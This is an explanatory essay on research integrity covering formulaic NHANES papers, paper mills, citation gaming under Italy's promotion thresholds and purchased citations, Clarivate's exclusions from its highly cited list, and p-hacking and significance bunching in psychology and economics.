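The search required words such as "NHANES" and "association" in the title, so it missed papers with less standard titles. The number of papers using the survey in any way also grew, but only about twofold between 2022 and 2024. The 341 papers in the table appeared in 147 journals, with an average impact factor of 3.6. Three families of journals published over half of them: Frontiers (22%), BioMed Central (18%) and Springer (13%).

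Authors can also choose which survey years to use. Suchak and colleagues looked at 14 papers about one index of inflammation and judged that ten had used only part of the available data. Two of the 14 concerned diabetes. One used 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Authors who try several spans and report the best one will find more false associations, but a partial span does not prove that this happened. Two of the ten papers left out only the final years, and 28 of the 341 used exactly the same span, 2007–2018, which looks more like copying an existing method than searching for the span with the best result.

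### What chance alone would produce

Suppose someone tests 1,000 pairs of an exposure and a disease, none of which are really connected. About 50 of the tests will be significant at the 5% threshold. Each of the 50 could become a paper, whose readers would see one significant result and nothing about the other 999 tests.

The 341 papers covered 169 exposures and 138 conditions, which can form 23,322 pairs. If no exposure were connected to any condition, testing every pair at the 5% threshold would still give about 1,166 significant results, more than three times the number of papers, so authors would not run out of results to publish. The published findings are not necessarily all false, since many exposures are associated with disease.

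Statisticians correct for this by controlling the false discovery rate. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

1. List the p-values from all the tests, from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of tests and divide by its place in the list.
3. Find the last result in the list whose adjusted value is 0.05 or less. Keep that result and every one above it.

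The second step compares the number of results that chance would produce with the number that appeared. Of the 1,000 unconnected pairs, the 50th smallest p-value will be about 0.05, so the ratio is about 1,000 × 0.05 ÷ 50 = 1. Chance accounts for all 50 results, and the method will usually reject them all. If 100 of the 1,000 tests had given p-values of 0.001 or less, their adjusted values would be at most 1,000 × 0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.01. Chance would explain only about one of those 100, so the method would keep them.

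Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, to 28 papers that each reported a significant association with depression. This version multiplies the adjusted values again by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/28, or about 3.93. It remains valid when tests are related to one another in any way, which suits a health survey, where people who eat badly may also sleep badly and weigh more. Four of the 28 results show its effect:

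| Place | Exposure | p-value | Usual correction | Stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| 15 | Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| 23 | Vitamin D | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.153 |
| 28 | Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.173 |

Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant under the stricter correction. The usual correction would have kept all 28 because every p-value was already below 0.05. Correcting only for published results misses the unsuccessful tests, and nobody knows how many there were. Applying the stricter correction to 28 tests is equivalent to applying the usual correction to 110. If researchers had tested all 169 exposures against depression and these were their only significant results, the usual correction would also keep 13. That makes 13 a plausible figure, but it depends on a guess about how many tests went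 unpublished.

The 15 findings that failed are not necessarily false. Physical activity is on the list twice, and it passed in one paper and failed in the other. A finding that passed also doesn't show that the exposure causes depression, since depression may lead people to exercise less. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful analysis of NHANES in which the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three simpler papers reported the link as a finding. Together they had 30 citations, while the careful analysis had two.

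### Who writes them

Two of the 25 template papers from 2014 to 2020 had a main author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Chinese universities had rewarded papers since the 1990s, with promotion and, for a long time, cash, and the survey data were also available before 2021. Career pressure may explain why people wanted these papers, but it does not explain why the number rose when it did.

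Free packages in R and Python, two programming languages common in statistics, have made the analysis easier by downloading NHANES data and preparing them for use. Language models then made the writing easier too. Maupin and colleagues had models rewrite three published papers with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, including corrections by hand, and all three got past a leading plagiarism checker. But language models probably helped to sustain the increase in template papers rather than starting it. The number of these papers had already tripled between 2021 and 2022, while ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and it grew at a similar pace afterwards.

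Another possible source is paper mills, firms that produce low-quality or fabricated manuscripts and sell places on the author list. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that a respected public survey gives a paper instant credibility, which a mill would otherwise have to get by faking data or images. A mill can correlate hundreds of the survey's variables and write up whichever correlations are statistically significant. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, which found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

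Maupin and colleagues think paper mills produced much of the repetition in NHANES papers. They found 411 papers that tested the same exposure against the same outcome as another paper, with at most small differences such as the age range. In one year, six papers linked the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease. Such repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, and the only plausible explanation they see for the surge is that customers were buying papers from the same hidden source.

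Coincidence could explain more of this than Maupin and colleagues allow. Their search covered 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, or 35,154 pairings, and 3,465 papers matched one of them. If each paper had used a random pairing, about 325 of the papers would have shared one with another paper. The number of coincidental repeats also grows roughly with the square of the number of papers, so one would expect repeats to rise rapidly when template papers do. Random choice would not produce six papers on one pairing, but interest in a fashionable new index might. Maupin and colleagues accept that one cannot tell from the papers alone whether they came from a mill or from researchers using a language model in a field they don't know well.

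Authors have exploited other datasets too. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publications from 36 health datasets with forecasts based on the years up to 2022. For nine datasets, publications exceeded the forecasts and showed signs of formulaic titles. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. For most of the nine, the growth came mainly from China, but papers using TriNetX, a collection of patient records, grew mostly in the United States, from 205 to 1,309 in three years. Many of these were for conferences, and the authors were mostly at medical schools.

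Open data did not always lead to a surge in papers. The number of papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas, whose data researchers can also download automatically, fell by a fifth over the same period. This may be because a tumour's genome is harder to reduce to one exposure and one disease.

### What journals did

PLOS, a non-profit publisher, announced in September 2025 that its journals would apply common standards to papers from public health databases, covering the research question and the age of the data. It named salami slicing as one of its concerns. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that both PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering papers that used only NHANES data. Authors now have to add experiments that support the finding, or data from their own institutions. The editor of *PLOS ONE* reported that the rejection rate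 for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%.

Ide and Nakayama worry that a rate of 94% may exclude honest exploratory work, and that editors may mistake inexperience for bad intent. They mention controlled access, under which researchers apply to use a dataset, as a possible solution. Spick and colleagues recommend this, together with registering the analysis in advance. But judging by their own figures, an application alone seems to be a weak barrier. Two of the nine datasets, one on ageing in China and one on intensive care, already required applications or credentials, and papers from both more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

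The total number of papers had not fallen by the end of 2025. There were 2.4 times as many NHANES papers that year as in 2022. But the new rules came late in the year, and many of that year's papers must have been through review before then. Maupin and colleagues suspect the rules may have diverted weak papers to other journals. Authors can also switch datasets, and the number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database that includes death records, had grown 17-fold since 2022.

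Genetics has had some success with a similar problem. Spick and colleagues recall that the field once produced many associations that nobody could reproduce. Geneticists adopted much stricter significance thresholds, pooled their studies and registered their designs in advance. They still needed to publish for their careers, but chance correlations were less likely to end up in papers.

### What the flood needed

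A paper mill has no scientific career at stake, because its writers do not put their names on the work. It is paid for each manuscript whether or not the finding is true, so payment per paper and low production costs are enough to keep it producing. Its customers buy places on author lists to advance their careers, and few would do so if no employer or committee counted papers. Any other buyer who paid by the paper could have created the same demand.

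The NHANES papers came heavily from one country, which the ease of producing them doesn't explain, because researchers everywhere could download the same data and code. Promotion rules are one likely reason. Suchak and colleagues suggest another, that small groups who had learned the template may have produced very large numbers of papers. It is hard to say how much each contributed without comparing otherwise similar hospitals or universities under different promotion rules.

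The false findings could have arisen without this kind of demand, or even a large number of papers. Suppose 1,000 researchers with permanent jobs each choose one pair of variables that interests them and test it once, honestly. If none of the pairs is connected and journals publish only results significant at the 5% level, about 50 papers will appear, and all of them will report false findings.

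## Citation thresholds in Italy and citations for sale

A template paper about vitamin D adds one to each author's publication count even if nobody reads it. An employer who wants to know whether other scientists used the work can look at citations instead. From 2012, Italy required scientists who wanted to become professors to first reach national thresholds that depended largely on citations, including self-citations.

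### How a few citations move the h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. A researcher therefore can't get a high score from one famous paper or from a long list of papers that nobody cites.

Suppose a researcher has ten papers and is about to add five self-citations, which are citations of their own earlier work:

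| Place | Citations now | Five added to papers 6, 7 and 8 | Five added to paper 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **h-index** | **6** | **8** | **6** |

The h-index starts at 6 because the sixth paper has seven citations but the seventh has only six. With one more citation of the sixth paper and two more of each of the next two, the researcher has eight papers with at least eight citations each. Two new articles could supply all five citations. Total citations rise by 4%, from 116 to 121, but the h-index rises by a third, from 6 to 8. If all five citations go to the most-cited paper instead, the h-index stays at 6.

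To find how many citations a researcher needs to reach an index of k, take the k most-cited papers and add up how far each falls short of k:

citations needed = Σ max(0, k − cᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here cᵢ is the number of citations of paper i. This researcher would need another 11 citations to go from 8 to 9, because the ninth paper has only two. Self-citation therefore helps most when someone has several papers just below the threshold.

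### The Italian thresholds

Italian universities had a reputation for appointing favourites. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) describes decades of complaints about rigged competitions, and reforms that achieved little. A 2010 law introduced a national habilitation, a qualification that scientists need to apply for posts as associate or full professor. The first round, in 2012, drew 59,148 applications.

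ANVUR, the new national evaluation agency, assessed candidates in the sciences on three measures: journal articles published in the previous ten years, citations adjusted for length of career, and a version of the h-index that gives more weight to recent papers. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, explain that the threshold for each measure was the median among professors already in post, so a candidate for full professor had to beat half of the existing full professors on two of the three. A committee of five then made the final decision.

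Two of the three measures used citations, so candidates had to pass at least one citation threshold however many papers they had written. ANVUR published the medians, so candidates could work out how many more citations they needed. It also recalculated the thresholds for each round, so more self-citation by existing professors could raise the thresholds for later candidates.

The rules also gave some full professors a reason to care about citations, since they had to pass thresholds to sit on a habilitation committee. But the citation thresholds applied in only 109 of the 184 academic sectors. Candidates in law, economics and most of the humanities faced other measures, such as the number of books they had written.

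### Italy's citations of itself

A researcher can also gain citations through a citation club, an informal group whose members cite one another to raise their scores. Members who never write together can keep their own self-citations low, which makes a club hard to detect. Baccini and colleagues looked for the effect of clubs and self-citation together by measuring how much a whole country cites itself, which they call its inwardness:

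inwardness = 100 × (citations from the same country ÷ all citations)

If Italy's papers from one year have received 1,000 citations, and 300 of those came from papers with an Italian author, its inwardness for that year is 30%. Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% for papers published in 2000 to 30.73% for those published in 2016, which took it from sixth place to second, behind the United States. The change came almost entirely in the second half of the period:

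| Rise in inwardness, in percentage points | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

International collaboration can also raise inwardness. When Italian and American scientists write a paper together, every later American citation of it counts as an Italian self-citation. But collaboration is unlikely to explain the difference, because Italy's rate was the lowest among the European countries at the end of the period and had not risen unusually.

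Italy's inwardness began to climb faster around 2010, before the thresholds took effect. Baccini and colleagues have a better answer to this timing problem than Butler had in Australia, because the figure for 2010 includes every later citation of papers published that year. If Italians began citing themselves more in 2013, the figure for 2010 would rise too.

The results for individual fields are harder to explain. Italy had the largest increase of any G10 country in 23 of 27 fields, including economics and the arts and humanities, where candidates faced no citation threshold. The database covers Italian humanities poorly, and some scientists subject to the thresholds probably publish in economics journals. In 2011, Italy had also begun a separate national assessment that scored many articles using citations. That could have encouraged self-citation more widely, in which case the habilitation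 was only part of the cause.

*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) later extended the comparison to 50 countries. It used a fixed two-year period for counting citations and added a stricter measure that counted only authors citing their own papers. The share of citations that came from a country's own researchers fell in most countries. Twelve countries, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, had unusual trends, and all twelve had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. Baccini and Petrovich examined these policies after picking out the countries, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

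### The rebuttal from the most-cited scientists

Newspapers in Italy and abroad reported the inwardness study as a national scandal. D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) replied the same year in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, using data on about 100,000 of the world's most-cited scientists, including 2,303 Italians. They divided each scientist's self-citations in 2017 by their citations from others. The typical Italian had a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, much like the typical French, German or Japanese scientist. D'Antuono and Ciavarella concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among Italy's scientific elite.

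Most of these Italians would have passed a threshold easily without citing themselves, so they had the least reason to worry about one. A normal ratio among them does not rule out a large increase among junior researchers. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suspected that the effect was concentrated among less-cited scientists, although their paper's title makes a broader claim.

Their data also contain some evidence for the other side. Forty-eight of the Italians, or 2.08%, cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them. In the other five countries they examined, the figure ranged from 0.21% to 0.56%. The United States had 18 times as many scientists in the data as Italy but fewer than twice as many who cited themselves this heavily. The 48 Italians were on average 84% of the way down their national ranking, nearer to the people for whom a few extra citations would matter.

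D'Antuono and Ciavarella also argued that evaluation had improved Italian research. Italy had 11.5% more scientists in the 2017 list than in a list based on 22 years of citations, while the other five countries had fewer. This suggests Italian scientists were doing relatively well in 2017, but comparing one year with 22 cannot show when the improvement began or whether evaluation caused it.

### Who changed most

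If the thresholds caused the increase, it should have been larger among scientists who needed more citations. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) tested this on fewer than 900 Italian academics between 2002 and 2014. It found a strong increase in self-citation among those who could benefit most, namely assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. Abramo and colleagues considered the method rigorous but thought a sample from four fields was too narrow for such a general conclusion.

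They carried out a much larger study of their own, with 15,037 professors in the sciences, comparing 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. For each professor, they counted how many of their own earlier papers they cited in each new paper. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a professor who has written more papers has more to cite. Abramo and colleagues allowed for this with a model of the form

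log(self-citations per paper) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + v

The x terms include the number of earlier papers the professor could cite, the number of co-authors, the range of subjects and whether the year was before or after the change. The last term, v, is the professor's personal tendency to self-cite, which the model treats as constant. Because the model uses logarithms, each coefficient converts into a percentage change. Self-citations per paper rose by 9.5% on average after 2012, and the increase depended on the professor's position:

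| Position in 2012 | Reason to want more citations | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor without habilitation | Needed it for promotion | +15.0% | 12.0 to 18.2% |
| Full professor | Might want to join a committee | +9.9% | 7.2 to 12.7% |
| Assistant professor with habilitation | Would need another for full professor | +4.2% | 0.4 to 8.2% |
| Associate professor with habilitation for full professor | None from the thresholds | +3.3% | 0.3 to 6.4% |

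Before the change, the average professor cited 1.74 of their own papers in each new paper, so a 9.5% rise is about one extra self-citation in every six papers, or roughly three in five years at the rate these professors published. Three citations would add little to a career total in the thousands, but they could be enough for a candidate one point short of the h-index threshold.

Few professors seem to have abused the system on a large scale. About 41% did not increase their self-citation rate, and only 22 out of 14,259 had an extreme rise. When Abramo and colleagues estimated each year separately, they found that self-citation jumped in 2013, the first full year after the ministry published the criteria. Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, who had some funding from ANVUR, found a similar pattern in *The practice of self-citations* (2019), which studied 35,673 articles by people who applied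 in 2012. Self-citation increased in 21 of 24 disciplines, though markedly in only ten.

This is roughly what one would expect from career pressure, since behaviour changed soon after the rule did and changed most among people who still had to qualify. The comparison is fairer than one between countries, because all four groups worked in the same university system and their papers appeared in the same databases.

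The middle of the table fits less well. Assistant professors who had qualified for the next rank would need a second habilitation to become full professors, but their self-citation did not rise significantly more than that of associate professors who needed no further habilitation. Full professors increased theirs more than either group. Some may have wanted to sit on committees, and others may have been helping younger colleagues, since citing a joint paper raises every co-author's citation count.

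Chance may also explain part of the difference between 15% and 3%. Before 2012, associate professors who went on to qualify had cited themselves 10% more than full professors after adjustment, and assistant professors who went on to qualify 13% more. Those who did not qualify had cited themselves 12% less. ANVUR counted self-citations, so it was more likely to pass people who happened to have cited themselves a lot in those years. Afterwards, their rates would probably fall towards the average and the rates of those who did not qualify would probably rise, even if nobody changed their intentions, as with the grant panel. But movement towards an average would not raise the rates of all four groups at once or produce a jump in 2013, so there is still a case for career pressure.

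### When a self-citation is legitimate

A biologist who continues her earlier experiment should cite it. Otherwise, readers could not check the method, and an editor might suspect her of publishing the same work twice. Abramo and colleagues call a self-citation illegitimate when the earlier paper contributes nothing to the new one. They did not judge whether each additional self-citation belonged in its paper, so we can't tell from their figures how many were illegitimate.

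Abramo and colleagues suggest that scientists who used to leave out relevant papers of their own may have started to cite them once citations counted. Baccini and colleagues consider only two kinds of citation, those that arise normally from research and those meant to raise a score, and they reach their conclusion by ruling out a sudden growth in the first kind. A relevant citation that an author adds because of the threshold fits both descriptions, so their argument doesn't show that the new citations were improper.

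For a hiring committee the distinction matters less. The researcher's citation count has risen either way, and the research is no better than before.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommended that evaluation agencies exclude self-citations, which is easy to do with the databases. This would remove the simplest way to gain from the rule. But in a 2007 study of Norwegian scientists, Fowler and Aksnes estimated that each extra self-citation led to about one more citation from other people after a year, and about three after five years. If that is right, authors would keep much of the benefit even after agencies deducted their self-citations.

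An agency also has to decide whether to exclude only an author's citations of their own papers or also a co-author's citations of a joint paper. In the Norwegian data, self-citations were 11% of all citations under the narrow definition and 21% under the broad one. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate was 92% under the broad definition, among the highest in the world, but below 25% under the narrow one. She had written nearly all her papers with a much more prolific colleague who often cited their joint work, so an evaluator using the broad definition might have penalized her for his citations.

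### Citations for sale

Authors can also buy citations, and a test for self-citation would not catch them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, found a service that offered to increase researchers' citation counts and tested it with an invented author. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, automatically collects papers and counts their citations. The team used a language model to write 20 papers for the invented author and posted them on public servers for unreviewed papers. Each paper cited the other 19, which gave the author 380 citations and an h-index of 19 before the team paid the service.

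The team then posed as the author, contacted the service and bought 50 citations for $300, or $6 each. At that price, the researcher in the earlier example could raise their h-index from 6 to 8 for $30. The citations appeared in other people's papers, so they would have looked like outside recognition.

One purchase cannot show how many scientists buy citations. The first part of the experiment also depended on Google Scholar counting papers that no journal had reviewed, and the Italian agency used two more selective databases. But Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at highly ranked universities and found that many consult Google Scholar when they evaluate other scientists, so a fake record there could affect who gets appointed.

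### Exclusions from a list of top scientists

Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science database, publishes an annual list of scientists whose papers are among the most cited in their fields. The Shanghai ranking of universities counts each university's listed scientists. Universities such as King Abdulaziz, which paid visiting scholars and claimed their publications, could therefore also gain by claiming scientists on the list. In 2024 Clarivate began extra checks on complicated affiliations. According to its *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), Clarivate does not usually accept a research fellowship as a scientist's main post.

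Clarivate first uses citation data to draw up a list of candidates, and its analysts then remove people whose records worry them. The reasons include excessive self-citation, groups whose members cite one another, retractions for misconduct and implausibly large numbers of papers. Exclusions have risen every year since 2021:

| Year of list | Candidates excluded |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 |
| 2022 | 500 |
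| 2023 | more than 1,000 |
| 2024 | about 2,000 |
| 2025 | about 2,400 |

Growth in the number of candidates explains little of the rise in exclusions. By Clarivate's percentages, 4.5% of candidates were excluded in 2021 and 23% in 2024. Those figures imply that the number of candidates grew by less than a third, from about 6,700 to 8,700, while exclusions rose more than sixfold.

The totals can't show how fast gaming has grown, because Clarivate also looked harder for problems. Clarivate (2023) attributed that year's doubling to additional criteria, and it had started to consider concerns from universities, websites and whistleblowers. For the 2025 list, analysts disregarded highly cited papers by people they had excluded the year before (Clarivate, 2025). Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* reported that the company had also applied its existing criteria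 more thoroughly.

Being excluded also does not prove guilt. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, a research organisation with a scientist on the 2025 list, noted that Clarivate had mentioned concerns about integrity without alleging misconduct. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list*, the people left off that year's list included very prolific authors, but someone who runs a large laboratory might publish that much honestly.

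Clarivate had so much trouble with mathematics that it dropped the field from its 2023 and 2024 lists of highly cited researchers. Mathematicians work in many small specialities and cite relatively few papers, so even a small group of colleagues who cite one another can put their papers among the most cited in the field. Clarivate restored mathematics in 2025, after its analysts began checking the field's highly cited papers before using them to select researchers.

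The latest list, from November 2026, has 6,802 scientists. Wang and Wan (2026), writing in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that Clarivate had again screened candidates for very high output, excessive self-citation and unusual citation patterns. Clarivate's guide to the list does not give the number excluded.

Clarivate keeps its thresholds secret because it thinks publishing them would encourage gaming. Italy published its thresholds, which helped candidates aim for them but also let rejected candidates check whether they had met them. Clarivate doesn't review individual cases on request, so a scientist left off its list may never learn why. Such secrecy would have been hard to defend in Italy, where people already suspected universities of favoring friends.

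### The h-index and scientific awards

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared scientists' h-indexes with the awards they had won. They used millions of articles in biology, computer science, economics and physics, with citation data from two databases. The correlation between h-index and awards had fallen substantially over time.

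They linked the decline to changes in authorship. Suppose a physicist belongs to a collaboration of 1,000 people and is an author on 60 of its papers, each with 100 citations. The physicist has an h-index of 60, and so does everyone else listed on all 60 papers. A colleague who has written 20 papers alone, with 40 citations each, has an h-index of 20.

Koltun and Hafner also tried dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. The member of the collaboration would then have a tenth of a citation per paper and an index of zero, while the solitary author would still have 20. Across the four fields, this version matched awards better than the other measures they tested, though it seems too harsh on people who build detectors.

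Awards are a useful check on citation counts because a scientist can't win one by adding references to a paper. They are still an imperfect standard, since committees have favourites and most good scientists never win a major prize. The correlation could also have fallen without any dishonest citation. All 1,000 physicists could cite only relevant work and still have high h-indexes, from which an employer could learn very little about what each of them had done.

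## Searching for significance in psychology and economics

A researcher may be able to lower a p-value using only the data they already have, whereas raising a citation count takes more papers, whether their own or other people's. Many journals prefer significant results, which gives researchers a reason to p-hack. In 2011 three psychologists worked out how often p-hacking would produce a false finding. Economists have since looked for signs of it in tens of thousands of published results.

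### How repeated tries produce a significant result

A psychologist who wrongly believes that the smell of coffee improves memory might test 20 people in a room that smells of coffee and 20 in a room that doesn't, and get a p-value of 0.12. She could then test ten more people in each room and check again. She could compare how fast people recalled words instead of how many. She could drop two people who answered suspiciously quickly, or adjust for age because older people tend to remember less. A careful researcher might do any of these things for good reasons. But if the psychologist p-hacks, trying such changes until the p-value falls below 0.05 and reporting only that analysis, readers will think she ran a single test with a 5% risk of a false positive.

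For k independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that none is significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. Therefore:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. From 14 tests onwards, a false positive is more likely than not.

Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the risk grows more slowly than the formula suggests. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured it by simulation. They drew random numbers for groups of 20 people with no real difference between them, ran a set of analyses, and recorded whether at least one was significant. They repeated this 15,000 times for each situation:

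| What the researcher can choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

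The combined rate reached 61%, whereas four separate chances would have produced a rate of about 36%. It was higher because the researcher can combine the choices. The researcher can test each of three outcomes at two sample sizes, with three kinds of adjustment and four ways of comparing the conditions, which makes 72 possible analyses. Even at a threshold of 1%, the combined rate was 21.5%.

Testing the data repeatedly during collection also produces more false positives than many researchers believe. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at the results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

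These rates would do a lot of damage to a field that tests unlikely hypotheses. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, a false-positive rate of 30.9% would produce 278 significant results from the 900 false hypotheses. Even if the researchers also detected all 100 true effects, 74% of their positive findings would be false.

### The Beatles experiment

Simmons and colleagues also set out to find support in real data for an impossible claim. They reported that 20 University of Pennsylvania students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the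 difference was an accident of which students ended up in which group.

The article then gave a full account of the same experiment, adding details that the short account had been able to leave out under the reporting standards of the time. The experiment had involved 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. They had also asked about the students' mothers' ages, their political views and the square root of 100, among other things. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

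Simmons and colleagues attributed most p-hacking to unclear rules and the wish for a significant result, rather than to an intent to deceive. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs might be reasonable, so a researcher can sincerely prefer the one that gives a significant result.

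They proposed that authors disclose their stopping rule, every measure and every condition, and show the results without any exclusions or adjustments. They rejected correcting the threshold for the number of choices, because nobody could say how many choices had contributed to a given finding. They also asked for at least 20 people per group. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later quoted a 2012 article that had cited them to justify avoiding a large sample, which it said might produce a false positive. A large sample does not raise that risk if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

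### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that these problems can affect even researchers who ran only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the data.

Suppose a researcher compares a treatment with a placebo in equal numbers of men and women. The difference looks larger among the men, so the researcher thinks of a plausible reason for this and tests only the men. If the difference had been larger among the women, the researcher would have tested only them. The researcher runs just one test, but it will be significant whenever the larger of the two differences is significant. If the treatment does nothing, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, the same as for someone who tests both groups and reports the better result. With five groups to choose from, it would be 23%.

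Gelman and Loken write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to exclude, adjust and compare. The usual p-value assumes that φ would have been the same whatever the data looked like. They think researchers usually compute T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), a later post on Gelman's blog, treats cleaning the data as part of the same problem.

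One of their examples was a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility, defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. An article on fertility and voting in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But the hypothesis did not specify which days to compare or whether to combine the two colours, and a difference in pink alone would also have fitted it.

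Gelman and Loken's argument is hard to check because it depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw. They admit that this seems paradoxical, but point out that a p-value also depends on data that might have appeared but didn't. A larger problem is that they can't say how many analyses the researchers might have chosen in a given study, so they can show that a p-value overstates the evidence, but not by how much. Later studies gave one dataset to many teams to see how far their answers would differ, and some journals now accept papers based on their methods, before anyone has results.

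Some choices that depend on the data are also much less harmful than others. Mark Rubin gives the example of a researcher who predicts that men have higher self-esteem than women, sees that the scores are skewed, and takes their logarithms to make them suitable for the test. He counts this as a forking path that raises the risk of a false positive. But the increase should be very small if the researcher looks only at the shape of the scores without knowing which belong to men, since the choice then can't favour either answer. Choosing between men and women in the treatment example nearly doubled the error rate because the choice depended on the difference that the researcher then tested.

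### Counting results near the threshold

Economists have searched published results for signs that researchers select for significance, since they can't watch researchers choose their analyses. An economics paper usually reports an estimate and its standard error. Dividing the estimate by the standard error gives the z-statistic, and a value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If nobody selected results by significance, values slightly above 1.96 should be about as common as values slightly below. An excess just above the threshold is called bunching.

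In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2015) collected 50,078 tests published in three leading economics journals between 2005 and 2011. They found many clearly insignificant results and many significant ones, but a shortage of results with p-values between 0.10 and 0.25. They argued that journals' preference for significant results couldn't explain this alone, because a journal with that preference should reject clearly insignificant results at least as often as nearly significant ones. They estimated that 10–20% of the tests with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.05 should have had p-values between 0.10 and 0.25.

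Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, then compared the four main methods that economists use to estimate causes. They gathered 21,740 tests from 684 articles, published in 25 leading journals in 2015 and 2018. The third column below compares the number of results just above 1.96 with the number just below, within 0.2 on either side. The last column gives their estimate of how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one:

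| Method | Where the comparison comes from | Excess just above the threshold | Advantage in publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | An outside influence on who gets the treatment, such as distance from a college | 18% | 4.7 times |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in affected and unaffected groups | 25% | 4.2 times |
| Regression discontinuity | People on either side of a cut-off, such as a pass mark | 3% | 2.8 times |
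| Randomized trial | Groups formed by chance | None | 1.9 times |

Instrumental variables looked worst across the whole set of analyses, with about 16% of the expected insignificant results missing. Economists who use this method also report an F-statistic, which by convention should exceed 10, to show that the outside influence is strong enough. These F-statistics bunched just above 10, which suggests that authors respond to thresholds in general.

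Economics compared fairly well with other fields. Across all four methods, it had 1.1 results just above the significance threshold for every one just below, whereas earlier samples from political science and sociology had more than two.

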